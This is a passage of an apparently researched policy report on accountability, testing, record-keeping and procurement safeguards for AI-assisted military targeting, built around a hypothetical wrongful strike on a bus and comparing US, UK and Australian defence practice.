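Unlike in the lift case, people knew, or could easily have found out, everything needed to prevent the strike, but no one person had all of it. The developer seems most to blame, for keeping quiet about a fault that could obviously kill people. The commander is also seriously at fault for lifting the cap without adding staff. The tester and the buyer did their jobs badly. The reviewing officer could have refused, but had 59 other flags to check in the same hour and no reason to suspect that the tool was especially unreliable with buses.

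If the developer had disclosed the fault in a report that the buyer signed for, most of the developer's share of the blame would shift to the buyer, and to the commander if the buyer passed the warning on. Sparrow agrees that manufacturers who disclose a limitation hand responsibility to those who use the weapon anyway.

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) points to another easily overlooked group, the integrators who fit an AI system into an organisation's existing equipment and procedures. The article is about decisions to go to war, but targeting tools need integrators too. At the headquarters, an integrator may have designed the screen that showed the officer a score of 95% but no information about buses.

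A criminal court would probably not convict any of these people. The Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to attack them, and everyone believed that the bus was a launcher. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for a similar crime, a standard that might cover a commander who knew that the checks were failing and carried on. Otherwise, victims' families can realistically expect at most disciplinary action, an explanation and compensation, as after Kunduz.

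### A named owner and a usable record

People are much easier to hold to account if the army has decided beforehand who owns the system. The Australian Department of Defence requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for every AI-enabled function. This officer changes as the system moves from purchase to service. Each handover must be documented, and the outgoing officer must first explain the system's risks, limitations and controls to the next one. Officers stay accountable for tasks they delegate, and officials stay accountable for what they contributed at earlier stages. A buyer at the launcher headquarters who moved to another post before the strike would still have to answer for their part in the purchase.

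Investigators also need a record of each nomination, containing at least:

- the image and any other data, with their source and age;
- the model version and its settings;
- the output, including what the screen showed;
- the human decision, with the officer's name, the time, the reason and any other evidence the officer checked.

Storing an image for each flag is cheap. At five megabytes per image, 590 flags a day take up about three gigabytes a day, or roughly one terabyte a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Video would need far more space.

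The record should include decisions made higher up, such as lifting the cap or accepting version 5. If it contains only the final approvals, the reviewing officer will be the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

The age of the data matters as much as the model version. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also traces the strike on the Iranian school in Minab partly to outdated intelligence. A record of who last checked the site's entry, and when, could show whether an analyst ignored a warning or never received it.

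Evidence also has to survive for a long time. States must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces, and no time limit applies to such crimes, as the ICRC's *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026) explains. Investigators may need to run the original image through the original model years later. They can't if the supplier hosted the model and has since deleted it, so the contract should require an archived copy. Someone outside the unit should also hold a copy of the logs, because the unit itself may be under investigation.

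### Learning from near misses

The headquarters could have discovered the fault before anyone died. Version 5 flags about 400 buses a day. Even if officers wrongly approved only one in 2,000, they would approve one about every five days. By then they would have dismissed about 2,000 others, and a single report that the version keeps flagging buses could have led the army to withdraw it.

People in civil aviation learned the value of such reports from a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976 American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no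 power to punish them. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

An army could copy most of this by sending reports to an office outside the chain of command and promising not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report. It should also avoid ranking units by their number of reports, since a unit with none may be hiding its mistakes. The incident repository in the Senate committee's bill would collect American reports, but people will use it only if they trust it. Australia's policy requires post-incident reviews and "appropriate reporting" but includes no protections for those who report.

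Targeting officers have weaker reasons to report than pilots do. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die from it, but a targeting officer doesn't know the people on a bus struck by mistake, and may never learn of the mistake. Besides waiting for reports, an army would therefore have to look for near misses itself, for example by reviewing rejected flags every week.

Confidentiality can't cover suspected war crimes. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report grave breaches by their subordinates to the competent authorities, according to the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*. The US Air Force faces a similar conflict between confidentiality and accountability after crashes, so it runs two investigations. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate board gathers evidence that the Air Force can release and use in legal proceedings.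 An army could do the same after a wrongful strike, as long as both boards received the original logs.

### The proposal for a register

Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme in which an independent register ties every AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation. For a military system, that would be the defence department. A digital document linked to the register entry would name the Accountable Officer and set out what the system may do. Changing the officer would mean formally amending the document, and no one could delegate more authority than they had.

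The document would also control the system directly. In a fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone carries its mission rules on a dedicated chip, which blocks any manoeuvre that breaks them, even if the drone loses its data link. The mission plan sets the limits of the drone's authority. For some kinds of engagement, the system could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

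A list of systems, versions and owners would be useful even without the rest of this design, and a ministry could start one in an ordinary database. The full design would make records harder to alter after a strike. In the bus case, it could also have detected that version 5 was not the version the lawyers had reviewed, but it would not have revealed the problem with buses unless someone had tested for it.

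Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the commander and the legal officer would still have to judge distinction and proportionality, and that the system would record a careless approval but not prevent it. They also acknowledge that badly drafted rules could do more harm than good. They leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper, and their claim that registration reduces harm still needs evidence because the simulations meant to test it are unfinished.

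### A commander without a standard

Good records are of limited use if nobody has said what the officer should have done. In an article for The Cove, an Australian officer describes a commander with 90 seconds to decide on a recommended strike. An ally supplied the model, and the ally's analysts, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours building the case. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Published Australian doctrine contains no answer. The commander improvises a check and authorises the strike. It goes well, but the commander thinks about the decision for the next six months.

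If the strike had gone badly, it would have been unfair to discipline the commander for failing to meet a standard nobody had written. The people who sent the commander there without one would have been more to blame. The Cove's article suggests procedures that units could try in the meantime. An operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item before deciding. A second officer would have to agree to the riskier strikes. Reading out four items takes perhaps 15 of the 90 seconds, so an army would need to test whether this improves decisions or just leaves less time to make them.

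### Secrecy and fear of prosecution

Secrecy can also block an investigation, as the case of the ally's model shows. Australia may have no right to see its training data, test results or logs. Australia could ask for access as a condition of using the tool, but a small ally has little leverage over a large one.

Armed forces can usually keep technical details secret and still tell a victim's family that a strike was a mistake, what kind of mistake it was and what they will do about it. Sometimes outsiders have to start that process. A joint investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

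Officers who fear prosecution have a reason to write down as little as possible, but a detailed log could also clear them. If the reviewing officer asked for a second image and the commander refused, the log may be the officer's only proof. Commanders have less to gain from detailed logs, so they have more reason to let them lapse. An army can counter this by treating a missing log as a disciplinary offence, whether or not the strike was lawful. It could also program the tool not to send a nomination forward until it has saved the record.

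## Whether limits cost speed and whether rivals must share them

Field trials, careful checks and complete logs take time. Opponents of guardrails object that the delay leads to deaths and lost battles, and that an army that limits itself gives an advantage to any rival that doesn't.

### The argument for speed

The reasoning of US officials in 2026 runs roughly like this:

1. AI helps an army find targets, protect its soldiers and win battles.
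2. Tests, reviews and approvals delay the arrival of AI tools.
3. While an army waits, its soldiers fight without those tools, and some of them die as a result.
4. These losses are greater than the harm that an imperfect tool would do.
5. Officials should therefore remove every step that the law doesn't require.

In the January strategy, Hegseth accepted the fourth premise by treating slow adoption as a bigger risk than imperfect AI. The June memorandum lists assurance, meaning work to keep AI reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it names no office to do this work and provides no money for it.

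The first premise has good support. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) notes that armed forces can now compete with much larger ones by using cheap, precise systems that rely on AI. In an older case, delay clearly led to deaths. US Marines in Iraq urgently requested nearly 1,200 vehicles built to survive roadside bombs in February 2005. The Pentagon didn't make them a top priority until 2007, and bombs killed hundreds of American troops in the meantime. However, safety testing caused little of that delay, because officials had chosen to add armour to older vehicles instead.

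Guardrails can affect three kinds of delay:

- Delay before fielding is the time that tests, reviews and approvals take.
- Delay in use is the time that people spend checking each output.
- Delay from distrust or failure is the time when an army owns a tool but officers ignore it, or commanders have withdrawn it for repair.

The argument for speed mostly counts the delay before fielding, but shortening that delay can cause a longer one if the tool fails. Suppose a trial of the launcher-finding tool takes 60 days, and engineers need another 60 to fix any serious fault it reveals. The army then has a working tool by day 120. If it skips the trial, it gets the tool at once, but a serious fault is discovered only after a wrongful strike, and the investigation and repairs leave the army without a working tool until day 240.

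If the chance of a serious fault is one in two, the average wait for a working tool is 120 days without the trial and 90 days with it. If the chance is one in ten, the average wait is 24 days without the trial and 66 with it. The waits are equal when the chance is one in three, so the trial saves time for an immature tool but adds time for one that probably works. When the trial adds time, the reason to run it is to protect the people a faulty tool would kill, who are not included in these averages.

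Shortening the trial to 20 days would make testing faster whenever the chance of a serious fault is above one in nine. Realistic data might help testers do this. Under an agreement signed in August 2026, Britain can train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, and it could keep some of that data back for tests.

The delay in using a tool depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose 60 flags reach one officer in an hour and each takes 2.4 minutes to check. The officer can check only 25 in that hour, and the last flag to arrive waits nearly an hour and a half. A launcher that stops for 20 minutes will have left by then. If the tool flagged only 105 vehicles a day, nearly all of them launchers, a flag would arrive about every 14 minutes and the officer could usually check it immediately. Most of the delay in this case comes from false flags, so better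 testing before fielding could make strikes faster.

### Whether trust speeds adoption

The Pentagon used to argue that guardrails save time. In its 2022 plan for responsible AI, it made trust the goal, on the grounds that troops who distrust AI won't use it effectively. In October 2026, Oliverio quoted Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology making a similar point, that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then work around it.

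It is plausible that units take up tested tools faster than untested ones, but there is little evidence for it. No public study seems to have compared the two. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent, precise recommendations can make operators too deferential, and experiments on automation bias give that warning some support. If operators defer to an untested tool, skipping the tests will speed adoption until the first serious accident.

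Evidence that removing requirements speeds adoption is also weak. Swarm Forge got new drone capabilities to trained operators in 90 days, but that doesn't show which tests, if any, the project left out or what they would have found. Even with its Barrier Removal Board in place, the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, and it has not explained why. The missed deadline at least suggests that waivable rules were not the only cause of delay.

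Skipping a step has led to losses in some past weapons programmes. In the early 1980s the US Army began buying the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, before completing realistic tests. The gun did badly in those tests, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985, after the programme had cost about $1.8 billion. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that the batteries' equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and that many training exercises had already revealed this. Neither system used modern AI, and cases chosen with hindsight can't show how often skipping a step loses more time than it saves.

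Failure doesn't always slow an army down, either. Cole and Wilkinson report that an AI algorithm is said to have identified the Iranian school as a target and that human oversight missed the error. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime. The American campaign continued, and the people harmed by the mistake were Iranian schoolgirls, so a commander concerned only with the campaign's speed would have had little reason to check how old the data was.

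### The argument from rivalry

The second objection would apply even if everyone agreed that a limit was good in itself:

1. Some limits make an army weaker against an opponent that doesn't observe them.
2. Neither side can reliably inspect the other's software.
3. Each side therefore does better without the limit, whatever the other does.
4. A government that accepts the limit alone is rewarding its rival at the expense of its own soldiers.

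Reuters (2026) used the term "prisoner's dilemma" for this problem in its report on the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain. The table uses invented scores to show how the dilemma works for an effective weapon that both sides would prefer to see banned, such as an autonomous weapon aimed at people. Each cell gives the army's score first and its rival's second, and higher scores are better.

| | Rival gives up the weapon | Rival keeps it |
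|---|---|---|
| Army gives up the weapon | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Army keeps it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival gives up the weapon, the army scores 4 by keeping its own and 3 by giving it up. If the rival keeps the weapon, the army scores 1 by keeping its own and 0 by giving it up. Keeping the weapon is better in both cases, and the rival can reason the same way. Both sides therefore keep the weapon and score 1, although both could have scored 3 by giving it up.

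Testing has different payoffs. Suppose an army gains two points by testing its weapons, because it hits fewer of its own troops and wastes fewer strikes, and loses one point if its rival's weapons also become more reliable.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Army tests | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| Army skips tests | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The army now does better by testing whether or not its rival does, so it needs no treaty or inspections. In these numbers, tests prevent more harm than their delay causes, which won't be true of every test. The army should shorten or drop any test that isn't worth its delay, regardless of what its rival does.

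Records also help the side that keeps them, even if the enemy keeps none. A headquarters that logs its target nominations will notice sooner that a new software version keeps flagging buses. Protection against deception matters even more against an unrestrained enemy, which is more likely to use decoys and false data. Human checks help an army whose tool is often wrong, but they can get a ship's crew killed if a missile is 13 seconds away. The rivalry objection therefore applies mainly to bans on effective weapons and to checks that take more time than a fight allows.

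Even a weapon ban can hold if the two sides expect to face each other for a long time. Suppose both have given up the weapon in the first table and one secretly brings it back. The cheating side gains one point a year until the other finds out and rearms. After that, it is two points a year worse off than if it had kept to the ban. Over about ten years, cheating leaves it better off only if the secret lasts roughly seven.

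Software makes mutual restraint harder to rely on, because a state can remove a limit with an update the night before an attack. If that attack decides the war, the other side can't respond, and the cheater avoids the later losses that should have deterred it. Restraint is more stable when a single surprise attack can't decide the war, or when the banned weapon needs hardware that inspectors can see.

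### What states have endorsed

Most voluntary agreements on military AI consist largely of measures that benefit the states adopting them. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. It contains ten measures, including legal reviews, training and testing, and requires accountable use within "a responsible human chain of command and control". An early version also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States had removed this by November 2023. Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by then.

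The number had reached 58 by late 2024, and the US government appears not to have published a newer count. The Trump administration doesn't seem to have withdrawn the declaration and still preferred voluntary norms to a treaty at the Geneva talks in November 2026.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. Each summit has ended with a non-binding document that states may endorse. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives the endorsements for the first two summits and the American and Chinese positions at all three. The figure for A Coruña comes from the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

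| Document | Date | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised by November | 47 by November 2023 | Yes | No |
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 35 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit endorsed the document there. Others joined later. Under the document, REAIM (2026), states should test systems for defined use cases, keep audit trails, and protect their data against poisoning, the planting of false examples. An army benefits from these measures even if no other army adopts them. The measures that need a partner are much weaker. They include exchanging information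 on policies and legal reviews, visiting each other's facilities, and considering arrangements for communication in a crisis. They are voluntary, and some are limited to what is "consistent with national security".

Ukraine and South Korea endorsed the document, although neither Russia nor North Korea did. This fits the view that most of these measures are useful even against an unrestrained enemy, but it is weak evidence, because endorsing a non-binding text commits a state to little. Poland and the three Baltic states, which also fear Russia, are not on the list of endorsers. Attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, so rivalry with Russia or China may not be the main reason that others did not endorse it.

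The first summit also led to an independent commission, GC REAIM, which the Dutch foreign ministry set up and former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun chaired. Its members included Kenneth Payne, who ran the nuclear war games with language models, and the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng. The commission's report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), argues that developers should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage. According to RSIS, the A Coruña document reflects only two of the report's five core recommendations, the ones on following law and ethical principles and on national policies that keep people responsible.

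States left out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, all of which need other states to take part. The nuclear omission is the most disappointing, because a state that automates launch decisions gains little advantage over a rival that hasn't. Yet every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, a year after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use. Governments seem more willing to declare this limit themselves than to accept a version written by others.

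### Russian and Chinese positions

Russia has told the CCW's experts that people should keep control of autonomous weapons but that each state should decide how. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in general. Russia has since promoted its own resolution, which a UN committee approved by 79 votes to 57 in November 2026. It covers only non-military uses, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

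In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to Cole and Wilkinson. This was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. It supports the claim that at least one major power isn't limiting its use of autonomous weapons, but it isn't evidence that abandoning limits wins battles.

China has accepted more in principle. In a 2022 paper for the CCW's experts, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that are lethal, have no human control during the whole mission, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, an off switch would be enough to exempt it, so China could agree to this ban and give up almost nothing.

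Jin, a commentator cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, attributes China's absence from the A Coruña list to its doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use" and its fear that the framework would lock in the lead of Western countries that developed the technology early. American officials have the opposite worry, that restraint would let China catch up. The two sides are equal in the payoff table, so it understates how hard it is to agree on a limit when each believes the other would gain more from it.

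Trump and Xi nevertheless reached an understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two versions of it the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover every nomination at the launcher headquarters. The other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would change very little, because generals and politicians already decide whether to launch major operations.

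Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Without a definition of "major" or a way to check compliance, each side has to take the other's word. They can discuss this through their AI dialogue mechanisms, which the two leaders have agreed to make good use of, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in September, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). A practical first step would be a crisis line for accidents involving autonomous weapons, similar to the crisis communication proposed in the A Coruña document, which neither country endorsed.

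## Turning a written rule into routine

An army that has adopted a guardrail still has to get its staff to follow it every time. Systematic practice means applying the same requirement to the same kind of use everywhere, whoever is in charge. RSIS (2022) described the Pentagon's task as making its principles "digestible, actionable, and repeatable" across its armed services, agencies and commands. One way to test for this is to see whether a practice continues after people change posts. If a headquarters keeps good logs only because one captain cares about them, the logs will probably lapse when the captain is posted elsewhere.

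### One rule from policy to revision

Traceability means that someone can find out afterwards which data, model version and human decisions led to an output. The Australian Department of Defence requires the relationship between a technology's inputs and outputs to be traceable, but doesn't specify who must be able to trace it, how quickly or for how many years. Somebody has to supply those details for each tool. For the launcher-finding tool, the rule would have to pass through nine steps:

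| Step | Who acts | Document | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Ministry's policy office | Directive | It states an aim and gives nobody a task |
| System requirement | Requirements manager, with a tester | Specification | The manager copies out the principle, which no test can fail |
| Contract clause | Contracting officer and lawyer | Contract | The supplier keeps the rights to the logs |
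| Test evidence | Test team | Test report | Testers confirm that a log exists but don't try to use it |
| Approval to field | Official accountable for the tool | Approval with conditions | The approval names the product but no version |
| Operator training | Unit's training officer | List of who has passed | Officers type "OK" as the reason for every decision |
| Monitoring | Analyst who doesn't work on the shifts | Monthly report | Nobody reads the logs |
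| Incident | Investigators from outside the unit | Incident report | The software has already overwritten the logs |
| Revision | Policy office and requirements manager | Amended directive and specification | The army fixes one tool and leaves similar ones alone |

The requirement could read: "For ten years after any nomination, an investigator who was not involved can reproduce it within one working day." Testers can check most of this by choosing 60 nominations at random from the field trial and giving their records to an outsider. If the outsider reproduces all 60, then by the 3/n rule the records are probably inadequate for fewer than about 5% of nominations.

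Machine learning makes the requirement harder to write. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that they often can't do this in a system that learns, because no line of code describes what a launcher looks like. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the original intent. Teams must also record the data's history from collection until the AI uses it. At the launcher headquarters, the specification might set a minimum number of bus pictures in the training data, and investigators could later check whether the supplier had used them.

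If each of the nine steps goes right 90% of the time, and failures are independent, all nine will go right for about 39% of tools. The true share may be higher because people can correct earlier mistakes. For example, a tester who can't reproduce a nomination can send the specification back if they have the authority to hold up approval. Other failures are permanent, such as when the software never saved an image that is needed later.

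A narrower approval might have prevented the bus strike. If the approval had covered only version 4, whoever installed version 5 would have had to show test results and get a new approval. The revision after the strike should cover every tool that nominates vehicles, because another headquarters may be using a different product with the same fault.

### How three ministries divide the work

The Pentagon writes guidance centrally and leaves most of the execution to its components. In May 2021 a Department of Defense memo set up a working council on responsible AI, drawing members from offices including the chief data officer's and the chief information officer's. The offices had 14 days to name their members, who were to be trained within another 30 days. The council wrote the 2022 plan, which groups its 64 lines of effort under six headings: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition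 life cycle, requirements validation, the wider responsible AI ecosystem and the workforce, according to GovCon Wire's *Pentagon Launches Strategy for Responsible AI Implementation; Kathleen Hicks Quoted* (2022). GAO notes that the department's next AI strategy, in November 2023, again left components to review their own policies and revise their rules as needed.

This lets the Navy and the Space Force adapt a rule to very different equipment, but two components could also buy the same targeting tool and keep logs of very different quality. The Pentagon is much firmer about data sharing. Under Hegseth's January strategy, CDAO can order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and components have seven days to justify a refusal to an under secretary, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). To enforce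 traceability, the Pentagon could likewise give a component seven days to explain why it has fielded a targeting tool without usable logs.

Under JSP 936, each major part of Britain's defence ministry, such as the Army, has one person in charge of the routine, the Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officer must make sure that every AI project in the organisation has appropriate assurance, and the leaders of medium- and high-risk projects must tell the officer about them. Each year the organisation's executive board sends the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check. When a system moves to another organisation, the officer there must understand and accept its risks.

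One officer who sees all the Army's projects can notice that two units are logging the same tool differently. But the board is vouching for its own organisation, so the statement is only as reliable as the audit behind it. The UK Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply. That is a sensible way to introduce a demanding rule, but the ministry should require a deadline in each plan, or teams could remain non-compliant for years.

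Australia makes an Accountable Officer responsible for each system, often a capability manager or a design authority (the official responsible for the system's design). The officer must also ensure that users receive training that matches the risk. After a wrongful strike, investigators would know whom to question, while identifying that person is harder under the American arrangement. However, two Accountable Officers might ask for very different evidence about similar tools. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre is responsible for developing ways to monitor compliance, and it would be useful for it to compare such cases.

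A ministry could combine all three arrangements. The centre would set the minimum for every log, a senior officer in each service would compare tools, and a named official would answer for each tool. But three people might then ask a project team for the same evidence in three formats, so the ministry should make them all work from one file.

### Toolkits and training

A toolkit saves teams from working out for themselves how to apply each principle. The UK Ministry of Defence has given its staff preliminary versions of several tools, including question sets for each stage of a project, examples of good practice and a template for a model card. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. In *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, an interview from December 2022, CDAO's head of responsible AI described plans to have a basic set of tools ready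 within a year. The office published its toolkit in November 2023.

People who already care about the subject are the most likely to use an optional toolkit. To reach the others, the official who approves systems could refuse any application without a completed model card. Some teams would fill in the card carelessly, but the official could send back the worst cards, and a tester could check a few of the claims.

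Training is hard to keep up because military staff move so often. Suppose officers arrive at the launcher headquarters throughout the year, stay for two years and take a course that runs once a year. They would wait six months for it on average, so at any time about a quarter of them would not have taken it. Running the course more often would help, but it would be more reliable to give officers an account on the tool only after they pass a test. The test could be to write a usable reason for rejecting a flag.

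JSP 936 calls for training that covers a wide range of scenarios, including unusual cases that force a team to return to its older methods. This matters for the launcher headquarters because officers who have always used the tool may not know how to search the images without it. The people who buy and oversee AI need training too. When the UK Ministry of Defence published the directive, it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role, so an organisation could fill such a role without an agreed standard for what the person should know.

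### What to put in the contract

Armed forces buy most of their AI, so much of this routine depends on what suppliers have agreed to do. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, divides procurement into six phases: assessing the need, specifying requirements, looking for suppliers, choosing one, managing the contract and reviewing the result. It describes the specification and the contract as critical opportunities. The specification determines what a test can measure, and the contract sets out what the supplier has to deliver and prove.

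GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is the best recent evidence on how this goes wrong. It reviews 13 purchases by the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. GAO examined 44 contracts and agreements. The sample isn't representative, but officials at every agency described the same difficulties: too few experts, unclear rights to data, vague requirements, uncertain test methods, slow procedures and unpredictable prices.

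The clearest military case is Maven, which the Pentagon first funded without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials then found that the contracts didn't specify enough to hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries the Pentagon needed. They have since added increasingly detailed requirements to follow-on contracts. They also gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. This is a good compromise between speed and care, as long as units don't start relying on a trial product before anyone has written its requirements.

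**Data and test rights.** The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought software that assessed disaster damage from aerial images, but couldn't share the results with some federal and state partners because it hadn't obtained the rights. An army could make a worse mistake with its officers' corrections. At the launcher headquarters, officers who correctly rejected all 495 false flags a day would label about 180,000 images a year, producing excellent training data. If the supplier owns those labels, a rival has to start without them, which makes it much harder for the army to change supplier.

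The army also needs the right to test the tool whenever it likes, on images the supplier has never seen. White House purchasing guidance for civilian AI recommends keeping test data from the vendor. The contract should include test runs in the price, because a unit will be tempted to run fewer repeat tests if the supplier charges for every image the tool processes. Officials can easily underestimate other charges too. The US Army rejected proposals to supply AI targeting software for a new infantry vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million annually.

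A company that has spent billions of dollars training a model won't hand over the weights to every customer who wants to inspect it, but testers don't always need them. They can measure error rates by sending images to a fixed version of the model on a government server, and investigators can rerun an old image the same way. Neither method reveals what was in the training data, so the contract could also let a few cleared specialists examine the data on the company's premises, or require a third party to hold a copy that investigators may open after a serious incident. If a supplier refuses all of these arrangements, the army can still buy the model for office work, but it should be very reluctant to use it for targeting.

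Most of the contracts GAO studied in depth were for services, which the supplier keeps changing after the sale. Such a contract should let the army decide when to switch to a new version and require the supplier to keep the old one running until then. Suppliers can reasonably object that maintaining old versions for many customers is expensive and may leave known security holes open. In response, an army could limit support for the old version to perhaps 60 days, and accept security patches immediately if its testers rerun the fixed test the same day.

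**Firms that integrate other companies' models.** Suppose the launcher tool comes from a small firm that has adapted a large company's image model, and the army has a contract only with the small firm. If the small firm's licence for the model forbids it to disclose changes to the model, it can't keep a promise to report them. JSP 936 requires suppliers that use third-party software to explain convincingly why that software doesn't undermine confidence in the result. The army should also read the licence before signing, and make one firm answerable for the whole tool so that the two companies can't blame each other for a fault. If the small firm has little bargaining power with the large one, the ministry could negotiate the model licence itself.

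Vendors can also add AI that nobody asked for. The General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that met no defined requirement. This is fairly harmless in building maintenance, but the same thing could happen to a map or database used in targeting. A contract could require suppliers to declare new AI features and leave them switched off until someone has approved their use.

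All these clauses take time to negotiate, and officials under pressure will drop some. FEMA used an existing contract for another AI tool because a new contract would have missed important deadlines, but the existing terms didn't let it require testing after the award. The obvious remedy is to write standard clauses in advance. The Pentagon's 2022 plan called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens when a system can't meet the ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin also propose that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test procedures. Some figures would have to stay secret for targeting tools, but a start-up could still learn before designing its product that it will have to save every target nomination.

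A ministry also needs people who can check whether a supplier has met the terms. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states should maintain their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, or oversee trusted outsiders who do it. In November 2025 Britain began piloting an AI Model Arena, developed with the company Advai, to compare models against the ministry's benchmarks. Such a platform can show a buyer which of five models handles poor images best, but it can't replace a field trial with the officers who will use the tool.

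### Passing on what buyers learn

Agencies should use the mistakes made in one contract to improve the next, but GAO found that none of the four agencies formally required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned a tool for detecting signs of suicidal thinking in survey answers because it didn't improve enough on existing methods to justify its cost. Officials recorded no lessons, although the department was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that their damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem, and FEMA renewed the contract for a year before later retiring the tool.

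Individual officials learned from their mistakes, as the later Maven contracts show, but colleagues elsewhere could learn those lessons only if they knew whom to ask. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require officials to collect lessons and send them to a shared government repository.

The most useful entry in a repository would probably be a replacement contract clause, since long reports can pile up unread. After the bus strike, for example, the army could change its standard contract to require error rates by vehicle type, and every later buyer would benefit without reading about the strike. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a repository open to civilian agencies can't describe how a targeting tool fails. The Pentagon could share the clause openly and keep the reasons in a classified version.

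### What to decide centrally

Central rules make practice systematic by setting the same requirement everywhere, and they save work. Airforce Technology reported that an earlier GAO review criticised the lack of department-wide guidance on buying AI, while various components had developed their own resources. If 30 headquarters each design a log, an investigator has to learn 30 formats to find out whether other tools also flag half of all buses. A shared format might let the investigator find out with one search.

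The argument for local control is that a headquarters knows things the ministry doesn't. A central rule requiring units to upload video with every nomination might work well at a large base but be impossible for a unit with a weak data link. A mistake in a central rule also affects every unit at once. It makes sense for the ministry to decide what a log must contain, its format and how long units keep it, while commanders set whatever depends on local conditions, such as the daily cap on nominations. Units that can't comply could apply for an exception with a named owner and an end date.

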